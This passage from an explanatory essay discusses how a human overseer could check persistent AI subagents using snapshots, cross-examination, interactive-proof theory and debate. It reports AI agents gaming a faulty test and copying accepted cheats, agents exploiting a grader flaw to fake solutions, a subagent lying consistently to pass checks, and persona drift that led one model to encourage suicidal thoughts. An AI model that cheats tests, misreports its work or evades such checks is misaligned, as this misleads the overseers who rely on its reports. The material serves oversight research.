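If H asks the continuing subagent for the length first, it can give the true length and then a false width of 39.7 metres. If she asks for the width first, it can give the true width and then a false length of 89.2 metres. In both cases, the second answer makes the dimensions match the false area.

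H could instead send each question to the same snapshot, taken just after the subagent gave the area. Both branches remember 4,351, but neither knows what the other has said, so each has to decide separately whether its own number is the one to change.

| Length from one branch | Width from the other | Area they imply |
|---|---|---|
| 109.7 m (true) | 48.8 m (true) | about 5,350 m² |
| 109.7 m (true) | 39.7 m (false) | about 4,350 m² |
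| 89.2 m (false) | 48.8 m (true) | about 4,350 m² |
| 89.2 m (false) | 39.7 m (false) | about 3,540 m² |

If each branch decides at random, the answers contradict the claimed area half the time. H can also use more branches. With three for the length and three for the width, all the answers fit only if all six branches change the same dimension, which has a 1 in 32 chance.

The model might follow a fixed rule, such as always falsifying the width. The branches then agree, so H finds no contradiction, but the width is the false number whatever order she asks in. She can look up the width of a football field and find that it is 160 feet. A model that has to answer from separate snapshots must therefore either risk contradicting itself or commit to a particular false statement that H can check.

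This method is much less effective at catching honest mistakes. If the subagent believes that a football field is 130 feet wide, every branch will give the same answer, 39.6 metres, and H will find the error only if she checks the width another way.

### Provers that adapt and provers that cannot

Computer scientists have studied a more general version of this situation, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s. A verifier with limited time questions a prover with unlimited computing power, who wants to convince the verifier that a statement is true. The prover may lie, and the verifier can choose questions at random. For a statement of length *n*, a good method lets an honest prover establish a true statement with probability above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. It gives any prover a chance below 2⁻ⁿ of passing off a false one, which is less than one in a million when *n* is 20.

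In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser compare a verifier questioning several provers to police questioning two bank-robbery suspects in separate rooms. Matching stories are more convincing when neither suspect could hear the other. They prove that several separated provers are exactly as useful as a single prover, which they call an oracle, that has to fix its answer to every possible question before the verifier asks the first one.

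With one prover that can adapt its answers, a verifier can check exactly the problems in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that if a fixed oracle replaces the prover, the verifier can check exactly the problems in NEXP. This larger class consists of the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, even if finding the proof would take much longer. Babai and colleagues attribute the whole increase to the fact that an oracle cannot adapt.

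They suggest thinking of the oracle as a very long written proof, from which the verifier reads only a few lines. An adaptive prover can write each line when the verifier asks for it, and so make it fit the lines the verifier has already read.

A snapshot is an oracle of this kind if it always gives the same reply to the same message, while the continuing subagent is an adaptive prover. Strong HCH gives H access to both, so she can hold a normal conversation and use snapshots to check it.

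Babai and colleagues describe a simple way to do this with two provers. The verifier puts all the questions to the first prover, then picks one at random and asks the second prover the same thing. If there are 100 questions and the first prover has adapted at least one answer so that it differs from the second prover's, the verifier has at least a 1 per cent chance of catching the difference. After 1,000 repetitions, the chance of never catching one is at most about 1 in 23,000. H could use an early snapshot of the subagent as the second prover, provided her questions make sense on their own. A snapshot could not interpret "What about a soccer field?" without the question before it.

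Hubinger asked what H could work out with a model that gives the best possible answers. These results from the theory of interactive proofs instead concern what she could safely accept from a model that might lie.

### Cross-examining an earlier copy

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of debate at OpenAI in 2019 with people in place of the two AI systems. The debaters argued about tricky physics questions. The aim was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

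Dishonest debaters evaded questions by ignoring them or pretending not to understand them. When the researchers changed the rules so that each round focused on one narrow claim, the dishonest debaters exploited words with more than one meaning.

One debate was about an iceberg floating in a tub with a large air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub doesn't overflow, because the air no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount displaced doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack, and judges found it hard to follow an explanation of the trick.

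Barnes and colleagues therefore let a debater question a copy of the opponent from immediately after it wrote the disputed text. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tell which meaning would now help the opponent. The honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflowing if the copy answers "only the ice", and the claim about displacement if it answers "the ice and the air". The rules let the honest debater ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any of the answers, so inconsistent answers don't protect the dishonest debater.

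The same rule raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with a trillion steps, and a full description of the computer's memory at any step is too long for the judge to read. The honest debater wants to ask what the memory contained halfway through, decide which half has the error, and repeat this about 40 times until only one step is left. Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater can describe each stage vaguely and decide later what the description meant. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the honest debater ask a copy of the opponent from the start of the debate about any single symbol at any step. The answers work like a complete record that the opponent wrote in advance, and the judge only has to read the step at which the record breaks the computation's rules.

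People can't make copies of themselves, so Barnes and colleagues suggested playing in teams of two. One partner leaves the room, returns when a dispute arises, and answers the question from the notes written up to the point in dispute. If the other team can tell the partner's answer from the debater's, the debater's team loses. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version. It would have the same weakness as Ought's use of replacement workers, since the partner knows only what is in the notes.

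In strong HCH, H cross-examines a subagent by sending a message to a snapshot of it. Debate has the further advantage that the opponent choosing the questions knows as much about the subject as the person answering. H may never have thought about icebergs and might not see that the word is ambiguous, but she can give the snapshot's pointer to a second subagent and let it choose what to ask.

Cross-examination doesn't help if nobody knows where the flaw is. Barnes and colleagues describe a researcher who argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure one argument was wrong, because its conclusion would have made a perpetual motion machine possible, but she couldn't find the faulty step. If a calculation has about a million steps and eight are wrong, an honest debater who has to guess which half to challenge every time has only a 1 in 131,072 chance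 of ending on a wrong step.

They also doubted that training would converge under these rules. Each debater has to be consistent with its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. They compared this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are the same person and a team loses unless both its members choose the same move. They thought this kind of game has no stable solution.

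### When the answer depends on human judgement

The proof by Babai and colleagues requires rewriting the problem as a formula of ordinary arithmetic, which is awkward for HCH. In such a formula, "*x* and *y*" becomes *x* × *y*, so the verifier can put in numbers other than 0 and 1. A false formula differs from the true one at almost every such point, so a few random checks reveal it. But nobody can rewrite "Would H approve of this paragraph?" in this way, because H can judge a paragraph but has no answer for a point halfway between two paragraphs.

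A result "relativises" if it still holds when everyone involved can ask a black box questions but can't use its inner workings. Geoffrey Irving argues that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because human judgement is a black box to the system that relies on it.

The NEXP result for separated provers doesn't relativise. Fortnow and colleagues prove this using a claim about every item on an enormous list. Suppose a subagent says that H would approve of each of a billion clauses, but she would reject one of them. If H reads 1,000 clauses at random, she has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Questioning snapshots of the subagent doesn't help, because they can all say that every clause is fine without contradicting each other.

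A subagent with a reason to disagree could point to the bad clause, and H would need to read only that clause. This is why competing provers keep their power when human judgement is involved.

| To check any problem in | If the verifier can rewrite the judgement as a formula | If the judgement is a black box |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers that can't communicate | Two competing provers that can cross-examine each other's copies |

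For tasks that depend on her judgement, then, H can't rely on snapshots of one subagent to get her from PSPACE to NEXP. She also needs a second subagent that gains something by finding fault with the first.

Irving sees the condition as necessary but not sufficient. A black box can represent human intuition, but the models will also have their own intuitions, which they may be unable to explain. He is also sceptical about the largest class, R, which strong HCH reaches with pointers. No computer has unlimited memory for the pointers to refer to, and he expects practical obstacles to weaken the result for a related scheme that uses pointers.

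*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) argues that debate needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth, and that real models may not meet these conditions. The paper shows that one prover is enough for some tasks that depend on human judgement. The main requirement is that the result would not change if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong.

Suppose an answer rests on 10,000 judgements and would stay the same even if 100 of them were wrong. To change it, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than 1 per cent of the judgements. If H redoes 500 of them, chosen at random, the chance that she misses every false one is less than 1 per cent. When some judgements depend on earlier ones, the prover could alter the earlier ones between rounds to suit the latest question. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that the prover start by sending checksums, which are short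 codes calculated from its lists of judgements, and show in each round that its current answers match them. This prevents the prover from using its memory of the conversation to rewrite the lists.

They report that other researchers have proved that no single-prover method can work for every task of this kind. The list with one bad clause is an example, since a single judgement decides the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. That reduces the effect of careless judgements, but whether a long contract is good can still depend on one ruinous clause.

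### Arguments that improve on the way up

A subagent can also mislead H without contradicting itself. Wentworth worries that persuasive messages will travel up the tree whether or not they are true, and this problem quickly becomes serious in a large tree. If each parent receives ten replies and passes on the most convincing one, a message that has risen six levels has been selected from a million. Wentworth adds that a message is more convincing if it leaves out the evidence against it, so this selection favours omissions even when every copy means well.

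All of this can happen in weak HCH, but persistence adds a second kind of selection, within a single conversation. A one-shot copy has one chance to convince H, while a persistent subagent learns which of its arguments she rejected and can try a different one in its next reply. In a good conversation, this is how she comes to understand something difficult. But the subagent could also convince her of something false this way, and she may not be able to tell the difference.

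One commenter suggested that HCH is vulnerable because its members rarely test anything, and proposed putting them in a science laboratory where they could run experiments on many of the sub-questions. A failed experiment would stop a false claim however persuasive it was. But experiments only help with testable claims, and people want HCH partly for questions that experiments can't settle. For those, H could show the final argument to a snapshot from before the conversation and see whether the argument is still convincing without the conversation that led up to it.

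### Changes in a model's character

A long conversation can also change how a model behaves in general. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. The main difference between the characters was how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. The researchers could then measure how far a model had moved from that assistant at each turn of a conversation.

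Coding and other practical tasks kept the models close to their default assistant persona. They drifted away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful and bizarre replies, without making the model less capable, by keeping its internal activity within the normal range along the dimension that measures closeness to this persona.

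These findings are fairly reassuring for a tree that works on technical questions. *ContextEcho* (2026) is less reassuring, because it found drift during long coding sessions. It tested 23 models from ten organisations, and the amount of drift varied widely. Some models changed almost at once, others changed after tens of steps, and one hardly changed at all. The drift mostly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, so the result doesn't show that their code got worse.

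One proposed cause of drift is that the original instructions lose influence as the conversation grows around them, as *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) explains. A 200-token instruction makes up half of a 400-token conversation, but only 1 per cent of a 20,000-token one. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and other researchers found in 2024 that an older model, LLaMA-2-70B, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

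Shortening the conversation may not be enough to reverse the change. In *ContextEcho*, compacting the earlier text did not reliably restore a model's original character, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely did. H could easily add such a reminder to her messages, but she would still have to trust that a subagent that sounds the way it did originally also reasons the way it did.

### How cheating spreads between agents

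*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what a subagent carries over from earlier work. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Agents were instructed not to write code just to pass the test, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish the task honestly.

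Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams and could read the code their teammates had submitted, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of these agents, 4 per cent cheated when the submissions were all honest, and 94 per cent cheated when the submissions included a cheat that the system had accepted.

Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record, so that only what they carried over from the first problem could influence them. In one experiment, the same agent continued in the same conversation. In another, a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

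| What the agent had from the first problem | Cheated again after seeing an accepted cheat | Cheated after an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 70% | 32% |
| Written notes only | 39% | 32% |

The gap is 38 points with the full conversation and 7 points with notes, and the 7-point gap is small enough to be chance. A parent who looked only at the second problem would see nothing in it to explain why the continuing agent cheated so often. This is a reason for H to replace a subagent once something has gone wrong, and to give the new copy the old one's notes.

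H's approval seems to matter a great deal. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat, with 20 per cent of warned agents cheating when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled "accepted". In a dialogue, "Good, now do the next one" might have the same effect as that label, so H should check a subagent's work before she praises it.

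Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading. H can do something similar by returning to a snapshot from before the subagent saw the cheat, but this doesn't affect other subagents who have already seen it.

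Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Over three further rounds the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. This may be because nobody had labelled the cheats in these networks as accepted.

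A shared library can spread a trick even faster. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. They had solved 37 in under an hour when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and 27 minutes later they had "solved" the other 34. Strong HCH has no shared library, but a parent might still spread a trick by recommending work that uses it to every other subagent as a good example.

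Some models may resist this kind of influence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and all involved programming problems with a faulty test. In most of them, Vaid planted the first cheat. The experiments therefore leave it uncertain how often subagents would pick up bad habits from ordinary work.

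### What H can check only if subagents persist

Memory also gives H evidence that one-shot answers can't. Suppose a subagent gives the correct area of a football field, and H asks how much of that is end zone. A subagent that worked out the area can say 892 square metres, but one that repeated a number it had seen may not know whether the end zones were included. In weak HCH, H can put the follow-up to a new copy, but a good reply would show only that the new copy understands football fields.

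The consultancy experiments are a reason not to rely too much on this, since judges often failed to get the key evidence out of dishonest experts, however long they questioned them. But those judges could only continue the conversation, and couldn't return to an earlier version of the expert or read the expert's notes.

Open notes let H see whether the subagent had a reason for its answer at the time. If the notes give the width as 160 feet and the reply implies 130, she can find the discrepancy without asking anything. Notes are less useful if the subagent's answers don't depend on them. H can test this by changing a number, such as the width, in a copy of the notes and resuming the subagent from that copy. If the area it gives stays the same, it didn't get its answer from the notes.

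Snapshots also let H find when a subagent changed. Suppose that after 1,024 turns it approves a shortcut it would have rejected at the beginning. H can put the same question to the snapshot from turn 512. If that version still rejects the shortcut, the change came later, and she tries turn 768. If the answer changed only once, ten questions are enough to find the turn where it changed, and she can then read what the subagent was told on that turn. A tree of one-shot copies has no such history to search. But H needs a question whose answer reveals the change, and she won't think to ask it unless she already suspects that something is wrong.
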